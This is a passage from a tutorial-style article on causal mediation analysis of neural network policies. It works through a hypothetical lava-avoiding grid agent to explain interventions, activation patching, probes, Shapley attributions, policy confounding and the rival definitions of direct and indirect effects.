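# Causal mediation analysis of a neural network's actions: observed associations, interventions and mediated effects

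## A policy network as a causal system

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for dividing the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sailors who get less scurvy when they eat fruit, because fruit raises their intake of vitamin C. Vitamin C is the mediator, and in this simple model the whole effect of fruit passes through it. Often only part of an effect passes through the mediator, and the analysis is used to estimate how much.

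The main definitions used in causal mediation analysis come from Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues popularised the approach for neural networks. That paper scored individual internal parts of a language model by how much of a behaviour each one transmits. The same approach works for a policy network, a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a score for each available action. A policy network might be a small network that steers a character through a game, or a language model that reads a web page and picks the next click.

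### The lava agent and its three arrows

Take an agent that walks across a grid in which some squares are lava. Its observation O is 1 when lava is visible on the left and 0 when it is not. Somewhere inside the network is a number M, a danger signal, which tends to run high when lava is near. The output Y is the score for turning right, and the agent's action A is a right turn whenever that score beats the scores for the other moves. (It pays to measure the score as well as the action, because a score can shift a long way without tipping the choice.)

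Three arrows connect these variables. The arrow from O to M means that lava in view raises the danger signal. The arrow from M to Y means that a higher danger signal raises the score for turning right. The arrow directly from O to Y represents any effect of the lava on the score that bypasses the danger signal. For instance, training may have produced a reflex to turn right when reddish pixels appear on the left.

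That last arrow, from O to Y, is called the direct path, but it need not correspond to any single connection in the network. In a network with millions of internal numbers, it represents all the routes from O to Y that do not pass through M. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), directness is relative to the set of variables in the model. If a researcher adds a second internal variable, some of what counted as direct may turn out to pass through it.

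Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger assumption than drawing one. As Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength might be zero, while omitting it assumes there is none. The drawing above has no arrow from Y back to M, which is a safe assumption for a network that computes from input to output in a single pass. Omitting the arrow from O to Y would be a much stronger assumption, and would need support from an experiment or from the network's design.

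### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model turns such a drawing into a list of equations, one for each variable that the model explains. For the lava agent there are two:

M = m(O, U1)

Y = y(O, M, U2)

The functions m and y are the mechanisms. The noise terms U1 and U2 stand for everything else that affects M or Y and that the modeller leaves unexplained. For Pearl, these are actual factors in the world, even if nobody has measured them. In the lava agent, they would include the rest of the picture, such as a coin on the left, and any random numbers the program draws.

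Each structural equation assigns the value of its right side to the variable on its left. If a symptom equals some multiple of a disease plus noise, algebra permits solving for the disease, but the structural equation rules out the interpretation that the symptom causes the disease.

An intervention replaces an equation. The intervention do(M = 0) replaces M = m(O, U1) with M = 0 and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill, on which the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If the knob is on high and somebody forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare but the knob stays on high, because the effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows. Likewise, do(M = 0) sets the danger signal to zero while the lava remains visible, so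 any difference the lava still makes to the score must come by the direct path. Over many runs, P(A given do(M = 0)) is the frequency of an action when someone forces M to zero, which need not match its frequency among the runs in which M happened to be zero.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular run had something been different. In a hypothetical example, let the danger signal be M = 2O + U1 and the score be Y = O + 3M + U2, where O = 1 if lava is visible and U1 and U2 are noise. Suppose that in one run O = 1, M = 2.5 and Y = 7.5. Solving the equations for the noise gives U1 = 0.5 and U2 = −1. To find what would have happened without the lava, we keep these noise values, set O to 0 and solve again. The danger signal is then 0.5 and the score is 0.5, which is 7 points lower than in the actual run.

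The same procedure can combine an observation from one case with the value M would have had in another. For example, we can leave the lava in view but set the danger signal M to 0.5, the value it would have had without lava, which gives a score of 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. No ordinary run with this noise produces that combination. Direct and indirect effects, whose formulas come later, are differences between scores of this kind.

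Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, associate observation, intervention and counterfactuals with seeing, doing and imagining. They use an invented population to show why imagining is the hardest of the three. Some patients in this population died without taking a drug, and the question is what share of them would have lived if they had taken it. The answer is about 2%, which Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate only because they wrote the population's equations themselves. No trial could measure this share, because patients who have already died untreated can't be given the drug.

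### What the weights give and what they leave open

A trained network avoids most of this difficulty. Mueller and colleagues observe that its computation graph, which records which numbers feed into which, is by definition a complete causal graph from input to output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts scientists cannot measure or set nearly as precisely. To carry out do(M = 0), a researcher pauses the computation at M, sets M to zero and lets the rest run. The researcher can also run the same input twice with the same random seed, which keeps the noise identical. A second run can therefore produce the counterfactual that remains hypothetical for the dead patients.

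This advantage applies only to the network itself, however. After the agent acts, its next observation depends on how its environment responds, whether that is a grid, a website or a person typing, and the rules governing that response are not in the weights. The advantage also depends on access, since someone who can reach a commercial model only through its text interface can change the input and very little else.

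Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab call it something of a paradox that neural networks are so hard to explain, since they are closed, deterministic systems with known causal relationships between all their components. A person can trace every multiplication and still have no idea whether the system is safe to deploy. According to Geiger and colleagues, the difficulty is that the known facts concern vectors and weights, while an explanation people can use must involve far fewer variables, each with an intelligible role. Nothing in the weights shows which quantities those variables should represent.

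The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the problem with a toy network that adds three numbers and has three internal neurons. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two inputs, stores this partial sum in one neuron, and then adds the third input. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records that neuron's value, which should encode 4 + 5 = 9 if the hypothesis is correct. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 3 and 5, where the correct output is 9, and overwrites the neuron with the recorded value. If the neuron holds the partial sum, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis, and agreement on all inputs would establish it.

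This operation, called activation patching, runs a network on one input while replacing chosen internal values with those recorded on another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the same swap an "interchange intervention". In the lava agent, it means running the network with lava in view and replacing its danger signal with the one from a run without lava. The meaning of the resulting change in score depends on which run supplies the value and which one receives it.

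Three neurons are easy to search, but a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. That count doesn't include weighted combinations of several neurons.

### Candidates for the mediator

Most current language models and some policy networks are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token's position. A typical layer has an attention block, whose "heads" move information between positions, and a feedforward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Information about the lava can therefore reach the output without passing through a given neuron or head, which is one form the direct path takes.

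It might seem safest to choose a large mediator that misses nothing. But if a researcher replaces the whole output of a layer, at every position, with its values from another input, the network simply gives the output it would have given for that other input, as Mueller and colleagues note. The entire effect passes through the layer, and this would be true of any behaviour whatever. So the useful candidates are narrower:

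- A neuron, meaning a single number in an activation vector. Researchers can list all the neurons and test them one at a time. Unfortunately, many respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and silencing such a neuron would remove much more than a danger signal.
- A direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of neurons with fixed weights (0.7 times one neuron minus 0.2 times another, for example). Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do. There are infinitely many of them, though, so some procedure has to fit the weights, and the procedure can settle on a concept that was never in the original network.
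- A decoded belief or plan, such as the squares where the lava lies or the route that the agent is about to take. Researchers commonly read these out with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from recorded activations. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is there to be extracted. Whether the network uses it is another matter, and the probe may in fact be responding to some other property that merely goes along with the intended one.
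- A written chain of thought, the text that a language model produces before its answer or action and that then becomes part of its own input. A language-model version of the lava agent might write that there is lava on the left and that right is safer, and then output its move. Anyone can read this mediator, and a researcher can edit it with a keyboard. The wording usually involves random sampling, so the noise term U1 is no formality here. The observation also normally stays in the model's input while it picks the action, which leaves the direct path open.

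Choosing one of these does not settle what it represents. "Danger signal" is a researcher's label for a number. If lava is the only red thing in the training grids, that number could just as well track redness, and nobody could tell the difference until the agent met another red object, such as a carpet. Mueller and colleagues raise the same worry about a language model that refuses a request. The mediator might represent toxicity or merely the mention of a particular demographic group, and the model would be much more likely to generalise safely if it represented toxicity. A patching experiment on the original grids could find that most of the lava's influence on the score runs through M, but the result would be the same whether M tracked danger or redness.

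We therefore want to find out how much of an observation's influence on an agent's action passes through a given mediator, and whether knowing that amount explains the agent's choice.

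## What watching a network shows and what intervening shows

Suppose a researcher logs a thousand runs of the lava agent. The agent turns right in 90% of the runs with a high danger signal and in 10% of the runs with a low one. An agent that ignores the danger signal can produce these same figures, so they don't establish that the signal causes the turn.

### A danger signal that does nothing

Let O be 1 when lava is visible on the left, which happens in half of all runs, and 0 otherwise. The danger signal M is either high (1) or low (0), and it copies O with probability 0.9. The action A is 1 for a right turn, and the agent's rule is A = O, so M has no effect on the action.

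About 500 of the thousand runs have lava, and M is high in 450 of them. M is also high in 50 of the 500 runs without lava. That makes 500 runs with a high signal, and the agent turns right in the 450 of them that have lava, so P(A = 1 given M = 1) is 0.9. Among the 500 runs with a low signal, the agent turns right in the 50 that have lava, so P(A = 1 given M = 0) is 0.1, a difference of 0.8.

Now the researcher sets M instead of watching it. Forcing M to 1 doesn't affect the lava, which is still there half the time, and the agent still turns right exactly when it is there. So P(A = 1 given do(M = 1)) is 0.5. Forcing M to 0 also gives 0.5, so the difference is 0.

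Two formulas show where the 0.8 came from:

P(A given M = m) = Σₒ P(A given o, m) × P(o given m)

P(A given do(M = m)) = Σₒ P(A given o, m) × P(o)

Both average the agent's behaviour over the possible observations, but with different weights. A high danger signal is evidence of lava, so the first formula gives lava a weight of 0.9 when M is 1. Setting M by hand is evidence of nothing, and the weight stays at 0.5. The observation is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes M and A go together whether or not either affects the other. (The gap would close if the part of the network that picks the action received nothing but M.)

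The second formula, known as the adjustment formula, has no do-operator on its right side. So it seems possible to calculate the effect of an intervention from the log alone, by comparing runs with the same observation. This works in this example, where the agent turns right in all 500 runs with lava, whatever the value of M.

But the method needs runs with every combination of O and M. If M copied O perfectly, no run would have lava and a low signal, and the log would look the same whether or not the agent's action depended on M. Real networks often have this problem. Without internal randomness, a network always produces the same M from the same complete input. If the researcher records only part of the input, M can vary between runs that look identical in the record, but something in the unrecorded part may influence both M and the action. The researcher therefore has to change M directly.

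### What a probe establishes

Probe accuracy is an observational quantity, like the 0.9 and the 0.1. In this example, a probe that reads M would predict both the lava and the right turn with 90% accuracy, but deleting M would not change how the agent acts.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present in an activation and being linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover it. Some non-linear probes recover grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones, so a linear probe's failure to find information does not prove that the information is absent.

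Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in a vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. The network keeps a token for each region of an image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's token with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same tokens, but patching an object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

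The summary token had a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network is still writing to the summary token in the middle layers, so what it writes later outweighs the patch. They checked the general pattern on 20 pairs of images, in one network on one artificial task.

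In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions falsely and studied a probe for truth in it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. They ranked the features by how closely each one lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each one. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common.

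When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high on both lists, the model's answer flipped on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The shared features did best, as expected, because the second ranking already estimates how much the output will respond to a change. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. So the features that the probe weights most can affect the answer, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features affect it most.

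A probe can still help narrow a search. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15. Intervening along the same direction had its largest effect at layer 5. Probe accuracy was perfect at that layer but did not distinguish it from its neighbours.

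### The whole input and one feature of it

Watching and intervening sometimes give the same result. If we consider the agent's entire observation O instead of the danger signal, and nothing else influences both O and the action A, then P(A given O = o) equals P(A given do(O = o)). Showing the network a chosen image then gives the same distribution of actions as waiting for that image to appear in a random sequence. The two distributions would differ in a simulator that used the same random number to place the lava and to break ties between the agent's moves.

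People usually want to know the effect of the lava in an image, not of the entire image. But lava comes with redness, glow and whatever else the level designer put nearby. If the network responds to one of these features, runs with lava will differ from runs without it even though the lava itself has no effect.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, built an early demonstration with a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of one arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. They trained agent A only on mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's side, and agent B on all four combinations of floor type and pill side. Both agents performed very well in the matched mazes, each going left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

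Déletang and colleagues then moved the pill without changing the floor. When they set the pill's location to the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536. Setting the floor type instead determined agent A's choice almost completely, while agent B's probability of going left was about one half. Someone who only watched agent A collect its pills would have wrongly named the pill as the cause of its choice.

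In another of their experiments, two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right simultaneously. One is a leader that moves at random, and the other is an imitator that tries to match it but moves at random 10% of the time. A log of their steps, however long, is equally consistent with either agent being the leader. Forcing the red agent to step left distinguishes the two possibilities. By the rules of the set-up, the blue agent should then step left in about 95% of trials if red is the leader, and in about 50% if blue is.

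### Sharing out credit among correlated features

The same problem has caused a long argument about Shapley values, a popular way of explaining a single output of a network. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Researchers apply them to a network by supposing that the features of an input become known one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the network's expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over all possible orders.

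A network can't run on half an input, however, so something has to fill in the features that haven't joined yet. There are two main ways to do it:

- The conditional version fills them with values that occur alongside the known features in the data. The expected score is E[f(X) given X_S = x_S], where S is the set of known features.
- The interventional version fills them with values from the data at large, whatever the known features are. The expected score is E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)].

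*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example that also applies to the lava agent. Suppose lava always casts a glow on the ceiling, and both appear in half of all images. The network ignores the glow and gives a score of 1 with lava and 0 without. The average score is 0.5, so an image with lava scores 0.5 above average, and that difference is what we have to divide between the two features.

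In the conditional version, knowing only the glow makes lava certain and raises the expected score to 1. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.5 increase, so each gets 0.25 on average. The interventional version keeps the probability of lava at 50% when only the glow is known, so the glow gets 0 and the lava gets 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct one. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, and an explanation of the program should not credit an input the program never uses. They were partly worried about SHAP, a widely used software package. Its official justification was conditional, but its calculations approximated the interventional version, and other researchers had begun changing those calculations to fit the conditional version, which they saw as an improvement.

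Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. The interventional version has to run the network on inputs that could never occur, such as lava with no glow. Because the network was not trained on such inputs, its output on them may reveal little about how it handles real ones. They also describe earlier work in which researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanation looks fair.

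The conditional version also has a problem, because the credit it gives a feature depends on which features someone chose to list. If a heat haze also always came with lava and were added to the list, the three features would get a sixth of a point each, and lava's credit would drop from 0.25 to about 0.17 with no change to the network.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between the conditional and interventional versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths using four features, which did not include body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features such as waist size. Credit for an unused feature would not help someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan. In a test on real loan data, they changed each applicant's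 features to the average, one at a time, starting with those that had the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and used the model only as a way to find those genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it gives some credit to genes that the model didn't use when it relied on a closely correlated one instead.

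Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the conditional and interventional versions agree only when the features are independent. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, since each follows from different assumptions. That seems right in general, but whether the glow influences this network's score is a well-posed question. It does not, and only the interventional version gives that answer. The objection about impossible inputs is still a serious reason to distrust some interventional numbers, but it doesn't make the conditional ones causal.

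Work on agents has mostly used conditional Shapley values instead. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) all do so, on the grounds that masking features can create states unlike any in the data. The 2023 and 2025 papers average over the states the agent tends to visit. The credit given to each feature therefore partly reflects the agent's policy, because the policy determines which features occur together.

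### When the policy makes its own observations

An agent's actions affect what it sees next. If the lava agent turns away from lava, its next view is probably clear. If an agent has a memory, it can therefore act differently when its view happens to be clear than when a researcher makes the view clear, even if the researcher records the whole current observation. An earlier sight of lava may have led to the current clear view and also left a trace in memory that still makes the agent more likely to move right. That trace would be missing if the researcher showed a clear view to an agent with no earlier observations.

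An agent can use the world as its memory. Déletang and colleagues placed a cue, either grass or sand, at the start of a wide corridor to indicate whether the agent should go left or right at the far end. The agent could see only one tile around itself, so the cue was soon out of sight. They tested one agent with internal memory and one without, and both chose correctly in at least 97% of ordinary runs.

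The agent without a memory moved to one side of the corridor when it saw the cue, then followed the wall. When Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along, the agent with a memory still chose correctly with probability 0.996. For the agent without one, that probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other. Only the push revealed that this agent's mediator was its position in the corridor, which is outside the network.

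Policies can also create misleading correlations during training. Miguel Suau and two co-authors named this "policy confounding" in 2024, and *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates it with a small world called Key2Door. The agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It observes its location, from 0 to 6, and whether it has the key. Opening the door with the key earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01.

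Training always starts at location 2, near the key. An agent that has learned the task fetches the key and then walks to the door, so it always has the key when it reaches location 6. It can therefore ignore whether it has the key and act on location alone. This shortcut fails if the agent starts at location 6 without the key, because it immediately tries the door.

Suau uses the do-operator to define when a policy confounds a part of the observation that the agent relies on, such as its location. The policy confounds that part if the reward or the next state has a different distribution when someone sets the part's value than when the agent reaches that value by following its policy. For example, when the agent reaches location 6 by following the best policy, the door will open. If someone puts the agent there, the door may not open, because the agent may not have the key.

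Even an agent that moves completely at random shows the correlation. According to Suau's figures, it has the key in 83.2% of its visits to location 6. The figure rises to 98.2% if the agent picks the best move 70% of the time, and to 99.9% at 90%. As the agent improves, it makes fewer visits without the key, and those are the visits that would teach it to check for the key.

An agent that checks for the key and one that checks only its own location both walk right at location 6, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them. Suau separated them by comparing the network's action probabilities with and without the key at the same location. Agents trained on raw Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of each action, could learn to largely ignore the key. Agents trained on advantages (the Q-value minus the average value of the situation) responded more to the key and also did well from the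 new starting point. This is because advantages give more weight to rare cases. With a random policy, trying the door without the key has an advantage of −0.695, compared with 0.305 for trying it with the key.

Suau tested this in three small worlds that he and his co-authors had designed to expose the problem, and he makes no claim about more complex ones. The remedy is also fragile, because rescaling the advantages within each batch of training data, as many implementations do, removed the benefit.

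### Sorting runs by the mediator

A researcher who can't set the danger signal M might try to hold it fixed by keeping only the runs in which M was high and comparing those with lava to those without. This comparison does not isolate the direct path if M and the action share an unmeasured cause.

Suppose each image contains lava with probability one half and, independently, a red carpet with probability one half. The danger signal is high if either is present. The agent turns right exactly when there is a carpet, and neither the lava nor the danger signal affects its action. The researcher records the lava, the signal and the action, but not the carpet.

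When the signal is high and there is lava, half the runs have a carpet, so the agent turns right half the time. When the signal is high and there is no lava, every run has a carpet, because nothing else could have raised the signal, and the agent always turns right. Among observed runs with M = 1, lava therefore appears to cut the chance of a right turn from 1 to 0.5. If the researcher instead forces M to 1, the carpet is there half the time with or without lava, so lava makes no difference to the chance of a right turn.

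Deng and colleagues describe the two structures that produce this result. The carpet is an unobserved confounder, an omitted cause that affects more than one variable in the model. The danger signal is a collider, a variable that two arrows point to. Lava and carpets are unrelated in the full set of runs, but among runs with a high danger signal, the absence of one implies the presence of the other. In the structural equations for the lava agent, the carpet would appear in both noise terms, U1 and U2, so they would no longer be independent.

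Someone with access to the activations can avoid this by setting M directly, which isn't possible with transcripts alone. Suppose someone with only transcripts collects the cases in which a language model wrote that the path was dangerous, and compares its moves with and without lava. In the cases without lava, something else in the prompt probably led the model to write about danger, and may also have influenced its move.

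## Direct and indirect effects, and the rival ways of defining them

A researcher who can set the danger signal M at will must still define which part of the lava's influence passes through M. That definition depends on what the rest of the network receives while M changes. Most definitions in use go back to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001.

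### Five effects from four scores

Write M(o) for the value the danger signal takes by itself under observation o, and Y(o, m) for the score when a researcher sets the observation to o and the signal to m. The reference observation o* is the baseline, here a view without lava (0), and o is the new observation, a view with lava (1). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there is no noise and the signal copies the observation, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. Suppose also that the scores for turning right are these:

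| | Low signal (m = 0) | High signal (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No lava (o = 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lava (o = 1) | 1 | 4 |

Ordinary runs produce only the 0 and the 4. To get the 1, the researcher leaves the lava in view and patches in the low signal from a run without lava. To get the 0.5, the researcher patches the high signal into a run without lava. Each of the effects below is a difference between two of these four scores.

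| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(o, M(o)) − Y(o*, M(o*)) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(o, m) − Y(o*, m) | 1 − 0 = 1 at m = 0; 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 at m = 1 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(o, M(o*)) − Y(o*, M(o*)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(o*, M(o)) − Y(o*, M(o*)) | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(o, M(o)) − Y(o, M(o*)) | 4 − 1 = 3 |

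The total effect is the change in the score when lava appears and everything downstream responds. The controlled direct effect is the change when lava appears but the researcher holds the signal at one chosen value. The pure direct effect instead holds the signal at the value it had without lava. Both indirect effects measure the change in the score when the signal moves from its no-lava value to its lava value. They differ in the input to the rest of the network, which has no lava for the pure indirect effect and has lava for the total indirect effect. When runs involve noise, each effect is an average over runs.

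Here the pure direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at m = 0, because the signal is 0 in every run without lava. The two differ when the signal varies among runs without lava. Suppose a red carpet raises the signal to 1 in a fifth of these runs, and affects the score only through the signal. The pure direct effect is then a weighted average of the two controlled direct effects, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.5.

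Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps this patient only when combined with aspirin. The pure direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because aspirin is held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is positive.

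Which effect to use depends on the decision. A manufacturer that hopes to eliminate the headaches needs the average pure direct effect, since patients would still take whatever aspirin they take for other reasons. Someone deciding whether to give every patient the same dose of aspirin needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. A developer who plans to lock the danger signal at zero needs the controlled direct effect at zero.

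Pearl also finds the pure direct effect in a US court's test for job discrimination, which is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race or sex but otherwise identical. The corresponding indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if men had the qualifications they would have had as women, while employers still treated them as men.

### Why no controlled indirect effect exists

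A controlled direct effect is possible because fixing M blocks the mediated path. The direct path has no such variable to fix, since it consists of every route that avoids M. Fixing the observation closes the direct path, but it also stops lava from changing the signal. So no way of fixing variables lets the lava act through the signal alone.

Pearl's pure indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping the observation at its reference value and setting M to the value it would have had under the new observation. That value comes from another run, real or imagined, and can differ from case to case.

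Robins and Greenland interpreted the total effect minus the controlled direct effect as the portion of the effect that would disappear if someone fixed the mediator at m. This difference need not be an indirect effect. In the lava table, the difference is 3 with the signal fixed at 0 and 0.5 with the signal fixed at 1.

The remainder left after subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect fails as a measure of mediation, though, in a simple case from *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022). In the lava example, suppose the signal is high in half of all runs whether or not there is lava, and the score is O × M. The average total effect is 0.5. The controlled direct effect is 0 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1, which leaves remainders of 0.5 and −0.5. Both should be 0, because lava never changes the signal and so has no effect through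 it. Naimi (2014) accordingly describes controlled indirect effects as defined only when the exposure and mediator do not interact.

### One total effect, two shares

In the lava table, the pure direct effect of 1 and the pure indirect effect of 0.5 add up to 1.5, well short of the total effect of 4. The other 2.5 points are the interaction, which appears only when the lava and the danger signal change together:

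Y(o, M(o)) − Y(o, M(o*)) − Y(o*, M(o)) + Y(o*, M(o*)) = 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5

So 4 = 1 + 0.5 + 2.5. The total indirect effect of 3 is the pure indirect effect plus the whole interaction.

This makes "the share mediated" ambiguous. For the same network and the same four scores, the share is 0.5/4, or 12.5%, if the numerator is the pure indirect effect, and 3/4, or 75%, if it is the total indirect effect.

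*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. The share mediated is 0% by one definition and 100% by the other.

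In an additive model the ambiguity disappears. If the score were O + 0.5M, the bottom-right cell of the table would hold 1.5 instead of 4. Both indirect effects would be 0.5, and the share mediated would be one third either way.

Both 12.5% and 75% are correct. The first is how much a high danger signal raises the score, as a share of the total effect, when there is no lava for the rest of the network to respond to. The second is how much of the score in front of lava would be lost if the signal had not risen, which seems closer to what people mean when they say the agent relies on its danger signal. But the interaction could equally well be counted as part of the direct path. If lava appears while the signal is already high, the score rises by 3.5, which is 87.5% of the total effect. Counting the interaction in both paths gives them shares of 75% and 87.5%. If a researcher reports all four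 scores, readers don't have to guess how the interaction was assigned.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which keeps the interaction separate. It splits the total effect into a controlled direct effect at a fixed level of the mediator, a reference interaction, a mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. In the lava table, fixing the mediator at 0 gives a controlled direct effect of 1, a reference interaction of 0, a mediated interaction of 2.5 and a pure indirect effect of 0.5. Fixing it at 1 changes the controlled direct effect to 3.5 and the reference interaction to −2.5, but these two still add up to the pure direct effect of 1. The mediated interaction remains 2.5.

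### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl's natural direct effect is the pure direct effect, and his natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect. Many later authors keep his meaning of "natural direct effect" but use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. Miles does this and describes it as common in the mediation literature. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, introduce the term the same way. One attraction of this usage is that the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum to the total effect, here 1 + 3 = 4.

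The natural indirect effect in the lava table is therefore 0.5 by Pearl's definition and 3 by the definition in these later papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the confusion by writing "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect" in full. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* uses subscripts instead, so NIE₁ is the total version, with the exposure held at 1. With any other paper, it's safest to check whether the first argument of Y in the formula is the reference observation or the new one.

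Pearl's own identity shows how the two versions are related. It concerns the reverse transition, in which the observation starts at o and changes back to o*:

total effect (o* to o) = natural indirect effect (o* to o) − natural direct effect (o to o*)

With lava in view, the lava agent's score is 4. Removing the lava but keeping the signal high lowers the score to 0.5, so the last term is −3.5. The identity then gives 0.5 − (−3.5) = 4.

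A companion identity swaps the direct and indirect effects. If the lava stays and only the signal falls, the score drops from 4 to 1, a change of −3. Subtracting this change from the direct effect of adding lava gives the total effect, 1 − (−3) = 4. The total indirect effect of adding lava is the pure indirect effect of removing it, with the sign reversed. In a linear model, reversing a transition always reverses the sign of its effect and leaves the size unchanged, so both identities reduce to the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

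The choice between pure and total indirect effects is therefore partly a choice of baseline. "Untreated" is an obvious baseline for a patient, and "no lava" is a fairly natural one too. But if a researcher compares lava on the left with lava on the right, neither is a more natural baseline, and swapping them swaps the pure indirect effect with the total indirect effect.

### The objection that natural effects mix two worlds

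Both kinds of natural effect need a score such as Y(o, M(o*)), in which lava is present for the direct path and absent for the signal. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss the problem of measuring such a score, using a trial of giving up smoking in which the mediator is high blood pressure after one month and the outcome is a heart attack within three months. Researchers can assign people to smoke or to stop, and might in principle set their blood pressure. They can't give a smoker the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker, because nobody has observed it. Without further assumptions, the pure direct effect does not correspond to any randomised experiment on these three variables.

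Statisticians usually fill the gap by assuming cross-world independence. Under this assumption, the outcome a person would have under one treatment and a fixed mediator value, Y(o, m), is independent of the mediator value the same person would have under the other treatment, M(o*), perhaps after accounting for recorded background features. Breum and colleagues note that even an experiment cannot verify this assumption. The two quantities arise under different treatments, and no person receives both.

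Two made-up agents show how much can depend on this assumption. Each has a hidden coin that lands 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest. Without lava, the danger signal equals the coin and a right turn always scores 0. With lava, the signal is always 0. The agents differ only in how they score a right turn in front of lava. Agent A gives it 1 if the signal matches the coin and 0 otherwise, and agent B does the reverse.

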